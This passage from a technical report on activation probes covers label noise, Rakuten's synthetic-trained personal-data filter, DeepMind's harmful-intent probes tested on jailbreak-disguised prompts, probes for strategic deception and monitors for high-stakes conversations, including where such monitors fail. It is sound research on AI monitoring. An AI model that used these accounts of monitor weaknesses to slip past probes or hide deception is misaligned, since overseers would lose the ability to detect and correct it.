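- Labelled negative: (1 − ρ)μ₀ + ρμ₁

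The difference is (1 − 2ρ)(μ₁ − μ₀). Random flips make the difference of means shorter but, in expectation, leave its direction alone.

LDA also uses the within-class covariance S, which the flips do change. Mixing the classes spreads each group out along δ = μ₁ − μ₀, so S becomes S + cδδᵀ, with c = ρ(1 − ρ). But by a standard identity,

(S + cδδᵀ)⁻¹δ = S⁻¹δ / (1 + c·δᵀS⁻¹δ)

The right-hand side is the old LDA direction divided by a number, so this direction doesn't change either. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) reaches the same conclusion for both methods in a different way.

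The damage comes from the limited size of the sample. The estimated direction contains random error as well as signal, and the flips shrink the signal without shrinking the error. Halving the signal has the same effect on the direction as doubling the error, which is what happens when three quarters of the data go missing. In general, n labels with flip rate ρ are worth about (1 − 2ρ)²n correct ones. The last column of this table anticipates a second effect, on measurement:

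| Flip rate | Signal that remains | Equivalent share of clean data | Measured AUC if the true AUC is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 81% | 0.86 |
| 13% | 0.74 | 55% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 4% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |

Label noise does less harm when there are more training examples. In the Gaussian example from the discussion of imbalance (Δ = 3 and k = 100), flipping 25% of the training labels lowers the true AUC from 0.82 to 0.69 with five examples per class. With 100 per class it falls from 0.97 to 0.94, and with 1,000 per class it stays at 0.98.

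Logistic regression has no such guarantee. Van Rooyen and colleagues restate a result by Long and Servedio, who constructed a dataset on which any amount of random flipping reduces unpenalised logistic regression to guessing. The dataset is contrived, with only three distinct points, all labelled positive, and the problem goes away if the classifier has a constant term. A strong enough L2 penalty is a practical remedy because it turns logistic regression into the difference of means, whose direction random flips don't change.

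The drawback is that the difference of means ignores the covariance. On one of the real datasets that van Rooyen and colleagues tested, its error rate was 19% both with clean labels and with 20% of them flipped. The error rate of a weakly penalised support vector machine rose from 5% with clean labels to 21% with the flips. Probes often gain a lot from covariance information, so a moderate penalty will probably work better for them than the extreme one. Nobody seems to have measured how the best penalty for a probe changes with the flip rate.

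### Measuring and tuning on the same bad labels

Flipped labels in a test set make a probe look worse than it is. Take a random pair of test examples, one labelled positive and one labelled negative, with a flip rate of 25% and balanced classes. In 56.25% of such pairs both labels are right, so a probe with a true AUC of 0.9 ranks the pair correctly 90% of the time. In 6.25% both are wrong, and the probe appears correct only 10% of the time. In the remaining 37.5%, both examples belong to the same class and the ranking is a coin toss. The measured AUC is

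0.5625 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.70

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove a general version, which also covers unbalanced classes and different error rates for positives and negatives:

measured AUC − 0.5 = (q₁ − q₀)(true AUC − 0.5)

Here q₁ is the fraction of examples labelled positive that are truly positive, and q₀ is the fraction of examples labelled negative that are truly positive. When the classes are balanced and both have the same flip rate ρ, q₁ − q₀ equals 1 − 2ρ, and label noise multiplies the difference of means by this factor.

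Small label error rates do more harm when positives are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are positive and 1% of all labels are flipped. Then 990 positives keep their label and 990 negatives are mislabelled as positive, so half of the labelled positives are wrong. By the formula, a true AUC of 0.9 is measured as 0.70, the same drop that a 25% error rate causes with balanced classes.

It also allows a rough check on CoLA. If a quarter of the labels in a balanced test set were wrong at random, even a perfect probe would have a measured AUC of only 0.75. The single latent scored 0.76, though it is surely far from perfect. So either the judges were wrong about many of the disputed sentences, or the label errors follow a pattern that is also present in the activations.

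Since the formula is linear, the better of two probes still has the higher measured AUC in expectation. But a flip rate of 25% shrinks a gap of 0.02 to 0.01 without reducing the random variation between test sets, so detecting the gap takes about four times as many examples.

Choosing a penalty or a layer on noisy validation labels is likewise unbiased, but much more likely to come down to luck. This probably explains why Kantamneni and colleagues could not tell from validation AUC which probe to use on their noisiest datasets. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives an idea of how much luck can matter. The study retrained probes for correct medical answers on randomly shuffled labels, which contain no information. Their AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but picking the best layer gave up to 0.622.

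AUC is a safer criterion for this choice than cross-entropy. At a flip rate of 25%, a text that is certainly positive is labelled positive only 75% of the time. Cross-entropy therefore favours settings that keep probabilities moderate, which usually means a stronger penalty than is best for ranking.

### Errors that follow a pattern

None of this helps a probe when the labelling errors depend on some feature of the text. Suppose a dataset has 100 grammatical and 100 ungrammatical sentences, and half of each group are long. A labeller marks 25 of the 50 long grammatical sentences as ungrammatical, so 12.5% of all the labels are wrong.

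| | Labelled grammatical | Labelled ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 75 | 125 |
| Truly grammatical | 100% | 20% |
| Long | 33% | 60% |

Length was unrelated to grammar, but the share of long sentences now differs between the two groups by 27 percentage points. The difference of means therefore has a length component, and a probe that uses it will give long sentences lower scores. If the same number of wrong labels (12.5%) were spread at random, the expected difference in length would be zero. More data reduce the random error in w but not the length component.

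Label errors that concentrate on hard cases are a milder pattern. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, trained logistic regression on three small tabular datasets and made label errors more likely near the class boundary estimated by a separate model. With about the same share of wrong labels, these errors never did significantly more damage than random ones, contrary to Uy's expectation, and on data from a gamma-ray telescope they did less damage at two of the eight noise rates, by 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points of balanced accuracy.

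*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption (2016)* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If errors become more frequent towards the boundary in a suitable way, examples that are more likely to be positive are still more likely to be labelled positive, so the correct ranking is preserved. The effect of the errors seems to depend on whether they vary with the concept itself or with something else, such as length.

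Automatic grading can easily produce the harmful kind of label noise. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the activations of two Qwen3 models as they solved hard mathematics problems. The stored labels marked some correct answers as wrong, such as "true" when the reference answer was "yes". Correcting these labels changed the AUC for detecting wrong answers by at most 0.004. But the probes had been trained on the uncorrected labels, so this result doesn't show what a probe trained on clean labels would have learned.

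The effect was larger for a classifier that separated problems the model could not solve at all from problems on which one step had ruined a promising attempt. Subhnil and colleagues compared it with the best baseline that used no activations, before and after removing problems with doubtful labels:

| | AUC, stored labels | AUC, doubtful problems removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model: classifier | 0.667 | 0.643 |
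| 4B model: best baseline | 0.618 | 0.578 |
| 8B model: classifier | 0.721 | 0.700 |
| 8B model: best baseline | 0.666 | 0.617 |

The classifier's lead grew, but both AUCs fell, even though removing random errors should have raised them. The researchers give two possible explanations. The wording of a question may reveal whether the grader is likely to mishandle it, in which case predicting grading errors had raised the baselines' AUCs. Or the filtering may have removed a group of truly unsolvable problems that were easy to recognise from their wording. Their data can't distinguish the two explanations.

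### Correcting the loss

If the flip rates are known, the loss function can allow for them. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to do this for any loss. When both classes have the same flip rate, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ρ) × loss for the recorded label − ρ × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ρ)

At ρ = 0.25 this is 1.5 times the first loss minus 0.5 times the second. Suppose an example's true label is positive and a probe gives that label a probability of 0.99. The ordinary loss is 0.01 if the recorded label is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. The corrected loss is −2.29 if the recorded label is right and 6.90 if it is wrong. The recorded label is right 75% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.01, which is the ordinary loss on the true label.

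This works on average over many examples, but it can fail when a probe has more dimensions than examples. For logistic regression, the correction subtracts ρ/(1 − 2ρ) times the score from the loss for examples labelled positive, and adds it for those labelled negative. This extra term has no lower limit, so when some direction separates all the recorded labels, including the wrong ones, making w longer drives the corrected loss towards minus infinity. An L2 penalty prevents this, and the extra term then pulls w towards the difference of means. With scarce data, the correction therefore acts much like stronger regularisation.

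Natarajan and colleagues also propose weighting the two classes differently when their flip rates differ. If labellers miss 40% of positives but never mark a negative as positive, errors on examples labelled positive should get a weight of 0.7 and errors on examples labelled negative a weight of 0.3. When the flip rates are equal, the weights are too, and the weighting has no effect. In practice, the weights can be chosen by cross-validation without knowing the flip rates. The method is designed to improve accuracy and mostly corrects the threshold, so it may not improve a probe's AUC much.

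On artificial data, both methods kept accuracy above 88% with 40% of the labels corrupted. Neither can correct for the labeller's bias against long sentences, because both assume that every example in a class is equally likely to be mislabelled.

### Finding the wrong labels

Confident learning, a method by Northcutt and colleagues, tries to identify the bad labels individually. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes it as one of two prominent approaches. For a probe it would work as follows:

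1. Split the data into parts, and get each example's probability from a probe that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an example if the predicted probability of the opposite class exceeds that class's threshold.
4. Remove the flagged examples or send them to a reviewer, and retrain.

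The first step is essential for probes because a probe with several thousand input dimensions can usually fit a wrong label it was trained on. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) adds that such methods depend crucially on the model they use, and suggests making that model's probabilities more reliable first.

Confident learning can miss most errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, found a wrong or unsure label on 11.8% of 40,000 test pages. Across eleven models, confident learning estimated an error rate of between 2% and 6%, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every page where the model and the label disagreed found 24 to 38% of the wrong labels, but about half or more of the flagged pages had correct labels. These models were image classifiers, but a probe that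 has learned a labeller's habit will miss errors in the same way. It will agree with the wrong labels on long grammatical sentences, so nobody will review them.

Relabelling only the test examples where a probe's prediction differs from the label has a further problem, because the probe's measured performance can only go up. Each correction turns an apparent mistake into a success, while the probe's errors that match wrong labels stay hidden. A reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the test set, without seeing the probe's score.

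A small set of carefully checked labels is more useful for testing than for training. With 25% of labels flipped at random, 1,000 noisy labels train a probe about as well as 250 clean ones, so 100 clean examples would make a worse training set. But if those 100 examples are a random sample of the noisy data, comparing their checked labels with the original ones estimates the error rate to within about eight percentage points. The comparison may also reveal a pattern in the errors, which more data from the same labeller cannot do.

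### Using a probe to label more data

A probe can also produce noisy labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) use a probe to extend a small set of human preference data, in which annotators say which of two answers they prefer. They train a linear probe on 500 labelled pairs, use its scores to label another 50,000 pairs, and fine-tune a language model on the resulting data.

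On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers, the probe matched the original labels on 57 to 62% of pairs, close to the rate of about 63% at which human annotators agree with each other. Asking the language models to choose gave 47 to 51%, which is no better than guessing. On Nectar, another preference dataset, the probe on the smallest model reached 75%, but Qwen3-14B reached 90% by judging the pairs directly. The case for the probe is therefore strongest where the model can't pick the preferred answer when asked.

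Labels with a 40% error rate can still be useful in bulk. By the (1 − 2ρ)² rule, 50,000 of them are about as useful as 2,000 original labels. Galatolo and Beloucif tested this trade-off with DPO, a common preference fine-tuning method, and had another language model judge the results. With 500 original labels for each side, the model trained on probe labels won more comparisons than it lost for four of five language models. Against a model trained on 2,500 original labels, it lost more often than it won for all five. For most of the language models, the two sides would be even somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels. The agreement with the rule may be partly luck, because fine-tuning is not a difference of means and a probe's mistakes aren't random.

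Models trained with DPO on probe labels did clearly worse than models trained on all 50,000 original labels. Label smoothing helped. It discourages extreme scores by mixing some of the loss for the opposite label into the training loss. On the smallest model, the share of comparisons lost fell from 63% to 33%, mostly because more comparisons ended in ties.

Galatolo and Beloucif recommend IPO, a variant of DPO, as more tolerant of noise because it often matched or beat training on the original labels, but their controls give reason to doubt this. On Nectar and a third dataset, UltraFeedback, IPO did worse with probe labels than with random labels in all ten comparisons, while DPO did better with probe labels in nine of ten. A method that does better with random labels is probably making little use of the preferences, so its tolerance of noise is little evidence of the quality of the probe's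 labels.

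## Detecting personal data at Rakuten: synthetic training, real messages

Rakuten, a technology company in Tokyo, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent before the text reached the companies that supply its language models. For privacy reasons, Rakuten could not train a filter on real messages, but a language model could write as many labelled training messages as it needed. The filter, trained on this synthetic text, had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

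Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), written by staff of both companies, reports that SAE probes handled this change much better than other probes. In the test on 113 datasets, by contrast, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the inputs changed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and its customer story *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* presents the project as a use of its commercial platform, Ember.

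### From a message to flagged tokens

Rakuten needed to know exactly which tokens to delete, so the probe classifies every token separately:

1. Split the message into chunks of at most 128 tokens. Activations tend to grow with the length of the text, and short chunks limit this effect.
2. Run each chunk through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that works alongside the model answering the user.
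3. Save each token's activation at the end of layer 12.
4. Convert the activation into SAE latents. The SAE has 32,768 of them, eight for each of the activation's 4,096 numbers, and learned them from English and Japanese web text.
5. Assign the token to one of five classes (name, address, phone number, email address or none) with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

The ordinary activation probe skips step 4 and uses XGBoost, which is also built from decision trees. The team tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on both kinds of input and kept the best classifier for each. They also report results for a random forest on raw activations, so that one comparison uses the same classifier for both inputs. The other methods compared were two attention probes, one on raw activations and one on latents, and DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that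 the team fine-tuned for the task.

### Results on synthetic and real messages

The team used three test sets. The first contained synthetic messages like those in training. The second mixed these with synthetic messages that imitated the formatting and class proportions of real traffic. The third contained real messages, which varied more in format and length and had different proportions of names, addresses and so on.

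They counted whole items, such as a full address, instead of single tokens. An exact match requires the probe to find the item's exact boundaries. A partial match requires it to flag at least half of the item's tokens as any kind of personal data. Exact matches are much harder than partial ones for long items. If a probe is right on 99% of tokens and its errors are independent, it gets all the tokens of a 20-token address right only 82% of the time, but almost never misses half of them.

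The SAE probe had higher recall than the activation and attention probes, and its lead over the activation probes was largest on real messages. Moving from synthetic to real data hurt the activation probes most, the attention probes less, and the SAE probe least.

The fine-tuned DeBERTa did at least as well as the SAE probe, with equal recall on exact matches and higher recall on partial matches. This makes the customer story's claim of "best-in-class recall" hard to defend. DeBERTa probably also needed less compute for this one task, because Llama runs here only to supply activations to the probe, whereas most probes reuse activations from the main model. Goodfire argues that many more probes could share those activations, while a fine-tuned model needs retraining for each new category, which may make it worse on the old ones. That argument is much stronger for a company with dozens of rules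 to enforce than for one with four types of personal data to detect.

The team also compared the probe with prompting a language model to find the personal data. Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score of 51% when prompted, against 96% for the SAE probe on the same model. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 performed about as well as the probe, at roughly 10 and 500 times the cost. The 51% may understate what a small model can do if the prompted Llama was the base version, which isn't trained to follow instructions. The study's appendix indicates that most experiments used that version.

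### Decision trees suit latents better than raw activations

One version of the comparison uses a random forest for both the activation probe and the SAE probe, which largely removes the concern that giving them different classifiers is unfair. A bigger problem is that both of the activation probe's classifiers are built from decision trees.

A tree splits the data on one number at a time, such as whether the 2,051st entry is above 0.3. This works well for latents, because a single latent may respond to phone numbers. In a raw activation, a concept is usually a direction spread over many entries. Suppose two classes are three standard deviations apart along a direction that uses 100 entries equally, and each entry has independent noise of the same size. The classes are then only 0.3 standard deviations apart on any one entry, and the best single split classifies 56% of examples correctly.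 If one latent measures the whole direction, a single split on it classifies 93% correctly.

XGBoost can add up many weak splits, but each extra split could fit a quirk of the synthetic text. Logistic regression combines all the entries at once, and it was the strongest ordinary probe on the 113 datasets. The Rakuten team tried it and still preferred XGBoost for raw activations, but they do not report how strongly they penalised the logistic regression or whether they compared the two classifiers on synthetic data. If they used synthetic data, they may have picked the classifier that fitted it best but transferred worst to real messages.

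The attention probes give this explanation some support, since they contain no trees and the team found them more robust than the tree-based activation probes. They still did worse than the SAE probe, even after extensive tuning, so trees are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

Class weights are less of a concern. Only the attention probes used them, and each weight was the square root of one over the class's frequency. A class that makes up 1% of tokens gets a weight of 10, while one that makes up 95% gets a weight of about 1. These weights make a probe flag rare classes more readily, which should raise recall, so they don't explain why the attention probes had lower recall than the SAE probe.

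The choice of threshold could matter more, because the team reports recall and F1 for each probe's final decisions, not AUC or recall at a fixed false positive rate. The class proportions changed between training and use, so some of the SAE probe's lead could come from thresholds that happened to suit real messages better.

### The label-corruption test

In another experiment, the team corrupted between 1% and 50% of the training labels. SAE probes generally outperformed activation probes at all noise levels. By contrast, SAE probes had shown no average gain under random label flips in the sweep over 113 datasets.

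The Rakuten test used a mild kind of label noise. It gave random personal-data tokens the label of a different type of personal data, for example labelling a name as an address. It never labelled them as ordinary text, so every label was still correct about whether a token was personal data. The types also remained learnable at 50% corruption. If the three wrong types were equally likely, half of all name tokens kept the right label and a sixth got each wrong one, so the right label was still three times as common as any other. With two classes, flipping half the labels would have left no information about the class.

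A labeller who overlooks a name makes a different kind of error by leaving it marked as ordinary text. This teaches a probe to miss personal data, the mistake Rakuten most wanted to avoid. The experiment did not include such errors.

On English text, SAE probes did not beat activation probes when the labels were clean, but they generally did in the corruption test. The corruption test used a random forest for the English activation probe, although XGBoost had worked better on raw activations in the main experiment. If the comparison with clean labels used XGBoost, the activation probe may have fallen behind because of the change of classifier rather than the noise.

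### Google DeepMind's opposite result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe that uses only a few latents should have less room to learn spurious features. They tested this by detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, using activations from layer 20.

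The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. The team disguised some harmful requests with four jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from other datasets and used two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making prompts innocent, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

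An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training set. SAE probes with about 20 latents fitted the training set and were nearly perfect on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on the out-of-distribution ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

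To find out whether the SAE was discarding useful information, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on its reconstruction of each activation. These are the losses compared with a probe on the original activation:

| SAE | Similar prompts | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was 16 to 27 times as large on the new prompts. The part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct hardly mattered on familiar data but did matter on the new prompts, so a validation set drawn from the training distribution would have barely revealed the problem.

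This test could hardly have shown an advantage for SAE probes, because the ordinary probe already had an AUC of 0.999. The researchers had also used SAE latents to clean the data beforehand. One of the best latents responded to question marks, which appeared only in the harmless prompts, so they removed this and other formatting differences. That cleaning helped the ordinary probe too, since it might otherwise have learned the same spurious features. At Rakuten, every probe could still learn any quirks in the synthetic messages that the team had not noticed.

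Of two comparisons on deception, one agrees with the DeepMind result and the other shows almost no difference. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research also tried SAE probes, and Smith and colleagues report that ordinary linear probes did better. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai trained probes on 1,000 examples and tested them on four unfamiliar kinds of lying in Gemma-2-27B. Logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.50 on raw activations and 0.48 on SAE latents. Neither is better than guessing, so the result is little evidence about which input transfers better when probes do transfer.

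### Why the results might conflict

Goodfire was surprised by its own result and lists four possible reasons for it.

The first is that the change from synthetic to real messages may be a larger shift than those in earlier studies. But SAE probes also beat activation probes on Japanese and mixed-language synthetic text, where there was no shift. A larger shift doesn't automatically favour SAEs either, since the "living room" latent failed in French. The kind of shift may matter more than the size. Rakuten trained its probes on both languages, so the real messages didn't introduce a new one. They probably differed from the synthetic messages in many small details of style and format, which a probe on raw activations could easily have learned to rely on.

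The second possible explanation is the size of the SAE, although other results make it doubtful. The SAE had eight latents per activation dimension, while most earlier SAEs had about 32. Larger SAEs tend to split one concept into many narrow latents, so a probe with few training examples may find only some of the latents it needs. But the narrowest SAEs in the test on 113 datasets had fewer than five latents per dimension and showed no average advantage, while the SAE probe did better in Rakuten's own Japanese-only experiment, which used 32 per dimension. Tillman and Mossing also found an advantage over ordinary last-token probes with an SAE of 512,000 latents, although their SAE probes could use the whole text.

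A more promising explanation is that the probes labelled individual tokens. An SAE may well have a latent for something as simple and local as whether a token belongs to a phone number, whereas harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once. Labelling tokens also rules out the pooling advantage behind several earlier successes, because the SAE probe and the activation probe classified the same token.

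Raw activations can also be enough to detect personal data if the probe uses individual token positions. *Speculative Probing* (2026) inserted synthetic personal data into long documents and trained probes on 1,000 of them, without an SAE. A neural network given a single pooled vector was right on 72 of 100 test documents, while a probe that used token positions was right on all 100. But the test documents came from the same process as the training documents, so this doesn't show that the position-aware probe would still work on real messages.

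The fourth reason is that Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese. This fits well with the comparison by language, where SAE probes performed best on Japanese and mixed text but not on English. An SAE trained on Japanese web text may supply knowledge of the language that a small set of labelled messages cannot. However, the Japanese experiment also used a different version of Llama and a different SAE design, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the language.

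Evidence from other languages is hard to use. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that SAE latents detected toxic text better than raw activations did in five languages. But the probe on raw activations used only the last token, so pooling may explain the advantage. The SAE probes also scored lower when trained on English and tested on another language than when trained on that language.

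Myra Deng, a co-author of the Rakuten study and Goodfire's head of product, gave a fifth reason in an early 2026 Latent Space interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. She said that SAE probes worked well at Rakuten largely because the data were noisy, and that probes on raw activations had done better in many of Goodfire's other cases, including ones with good datasets. The sweep over 113 datasets doesn't rule out her explanation, because noise in synthetic messages may follow patterns that random label flips don't reproduce.

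Goodfire's classifier could use all 32,768 latents, while the DeepMind probes used at most 50. Goodfire does not list this among the differences between the studies.

| Study | Latents the SAE probe could use | Did pooling favour the SAE probe? | SAE probe against ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | 32,768 | No | Better |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 | No | Worse under shift |
| 113 datasets, main test | 16 or 128 | No | No average gain |
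| Tillman and Mossing | About 1,000 | Yes | Better |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All, at least 16,000 | Yes | Better |
| Moustafa and colleagues | 131,072 | No | About equal |

SAE probes won only where they could use at least a thousand latents. Having many latents was not enough, since it made no difference in the deception test, and two of the three wins also benefited from pooling. Still, probes restricted to a few latents test the narrower idea that a handful of interpretable features is enough for the task. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Sam Marks of Anthropic did not necessarily expect probes on a few latents to generalise much better than ordinary probes, even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable latents.

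One reason is that spurious features can have latents too. An SAE that represents "phone number" cleanly may represent "polite synthetic message" just as cleanly, and the training labels don't determine which latent the probe uses. Another difficulty, which affects both kinds of probe, is that familiar concepts can appear in new combinations at test time. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies this problem. When there are more concepts than activation dimensions, even a linear probe that works on the combinations in its training data can fail on a new one. The paper still argues against abandoning sparse coding, the general approach behind SAEs, in favour of linear probes.

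### A result that outsiders cannot repeat

Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that SAEs work. At the time of the interview, it announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and in November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported interest from a possible buyer. The company has been fairly open about unfavourable results. Its study includes the strong DeBERTa baseline, and Deng volunteered that raw activations often win. But this also means that the published success comes from a larger set of comparisons, many of which raw activations won, so it is weaker evidence of how SAE probes would perform on a new task.

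No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026, and outsiders cannot repeat the central test because Rakuten's messages are private. They could still check the main doubts about it by training on synthetic messages and testing on a public collection of real text with labelled personal data. They could also include a well-tuned logistic regression on raw activations and set every method's threshold to the same false positive rate.

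## Detecting high-stakes conversations with a few examples from deployment

Rakuten could not train on any real messages, but many operators can label at least a few dozen. McKenzie and colleagues measured how much these labels help probes detect high-stakes conversations, in which the text suggests that significant harm could follow. They trained the probes on about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o, tested them on six outside datasets, and then added small numbers of labelled examples from the same sources as the test data. The data are public, so other researchers have been able to check and extend the results.

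The probes use activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. Each activation is a vector of 8,192 numbers. The team chose this layer by cross-validation on the synthetic texts alone.

### Writing training texts without giveaway words

When the team simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied on particular words to convey the stakes. They switched to a longer procedure:

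1. GPT-4o wrote situations in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic, kind of people and type of impact. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste, while another class loses interest in its composting project.
2. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a message that someone in each situation might send. The two messages had the same tone, style, language and approximate length. The languages were English, French, German and Hindi.
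3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its own confidence. The team dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8.
4. The team trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, and removed messages dominated by its most telling words.

Pairing makes each tone and language equally common in both classes, so detecting them doesn't help a probe tell the classes apart. The word filter similarly balances vocabulary. Suppose "emergency" appears in 90 high-stakes messages and 10 low-stakes ones. Removing 80 of the 90 leaves the word equally common in both classes, but also discards many descriptions of real emergencies.

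There is little evidence that the filter helped. McKenzie and colleagues report that a bag-of-words classifier correctly labelled 88.9% of their training data. If that figure describes the filtered data, word counts alone still predict most of the labels. The finished probe also responded wrongly to some words. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the team deleted "emergency". Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, tried a similar filter on synthetic texts written to fool probes. Over 1,080 training runs, the filter changed the average AUC by 0.0001.

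The probe uses more than vocabulary, because a word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic texts did far worse than the probe on the outside datasets. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found a much smaller difference on this benchmark, with an AUC of 0.940 for a word-based classifier and 0.945 for an activation probe. The counts in Gao's results match one of the six datasets, a collection of medical reports, and Gao may have trained both classifiers on reports from that collection. That could explain the smaller difference, because word counts work much better when the test and training documents share vocabulary.

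### Six test sets without the difficult cases

The synthetic texts average 99 tokens and contain a single message. Most of the test data look quite different:

| Dataset | Contents | Test examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts in several languages meant to elicit harm | 1,513 | 23 |
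| ToolACE | AI agents using software tools | 734 | 804 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |

ToolACE is also synthetic, though a different process produced it. The first, third, fourth and last datasets also have development examples, which the team used to compare methods and later to adapt the probes. Aya Redteaming and Mental Health have none, so they more cleanly test how the probes handle unfamiliar data.

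GPT-4o rated the test examples too, and the team again removed those with middling stakes or low confidence. A deployed monitor has to score these conversations as well. Suppose a probe ranks a clear high-stakes case above a clear low-stakes one 95% of the time, orders a clear case and an ambiguous one correctly 75% of the time, and guesses between two ambiguous ones. On clear cases alone its AUC is 0.95. If half of each class is ambiguous, the AUC is

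0.25 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.74

These numbers are invented, but removing ambiguous cases almost certainly raised the measured AUC to some extent.

The team also balanced the classes, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary traffic, where high-stakes conversations are presumably much rarer.

GPT-4o wrote the training texts and labelled both the training and test data, so a probe that learned to match GPT-4o's judgements of what is high-stakes would score well even where people disagree with them. Members of the team checked 20 examples from each test set and agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of them, but with each other on only 78%. That is close to the 77% (0.87² + 0.13²) expected if GPT-4o were always right and each reviewer independently erred 13% of the time. On Aya Redteaming, where many prompts depend on cultural knowledge, agreement with GPT-4o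 fell to 75% and agreement between reviewers to 58%. The labels are therefore reasonable overall but doubtful on that dataset.

### Results without deployment examples

The team compared six pooling rules, including two that they believe were new to probing. One averages the scores in every window of 40 tokens and takes the highest average. The other, softmax pooling, weights each token by its own score:

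Σⱼ αⱼ (w·xⱼ), with αⱼ = exp(w·xⱼ/5) / Σₖ exp(w·xₖ/5)

It works like attention pooling, except that one vector both scores and weights the tokens.

Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them. All three use the whole text, which often matters for judging stakes. Last-token pooling was consistently poor. The two pooling rules based on a maximum nearly matched the best on the doctor-patient conversations, possibly because a few specific words reveal the stakes there.

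With few training examples, the mean probe was the best choice, and the attention and softmax probes needed about 100 examples to overtake it. A likely reason is that an inaccurate w causes two errors under softmax pooling, because it gives tokens the wrong scores and also puts the most weight on the wrong tokens. The mean probe weights all tokens equally whatever it has learned. The attention probe also has two vectors to learn, but the softmax probe has only one, so the number of vectors can't explain why it needed more examples than the mean probe.

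Learned attention weights can fail even with the full training set. For a request about a signal jammer, the attention probe gave "jammer" a high-stakes score but put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes", and classified the request as low-stakes.

The attention probe had an AUC above 0.99 on synthetic test texts and an average of 0.916 on the six outside datasets. Probes on smaller models did nearly as well, with 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. Asking Llama-3.3-70B directly whether a conversation was high-stakes gave 0.929. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected about 43% of high-stakes cases and the best LLM classifier detected about 55%. The team considers a false positive rate of 20 to 40% acceptable for a first filter.

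The 1% results are imprecise on MTS Dialog, which has only 43 low-stakes test examples.

Relative to LLM classifiers, the probes did worst on Mental Health. They often flagged very short posts that gave no context, and longer posts in which people described depression alongside ways of coping. On ToolACE they missed cases whose stakes depended on the setting, such as an agent looking up a share price for a trading company. Some of the ToolACE labels may also be wrong. When Claude Opus 5 audited the contested examples for Checkervarty, it rejected about a fifth of them.

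### A new language costs less than a new kind of text

In a five-week project in early 2026, Wiryadi tested whether these probes work in a language that was absent from their training data. The test used the outside datasets translated into Indonesian, with no retraining:

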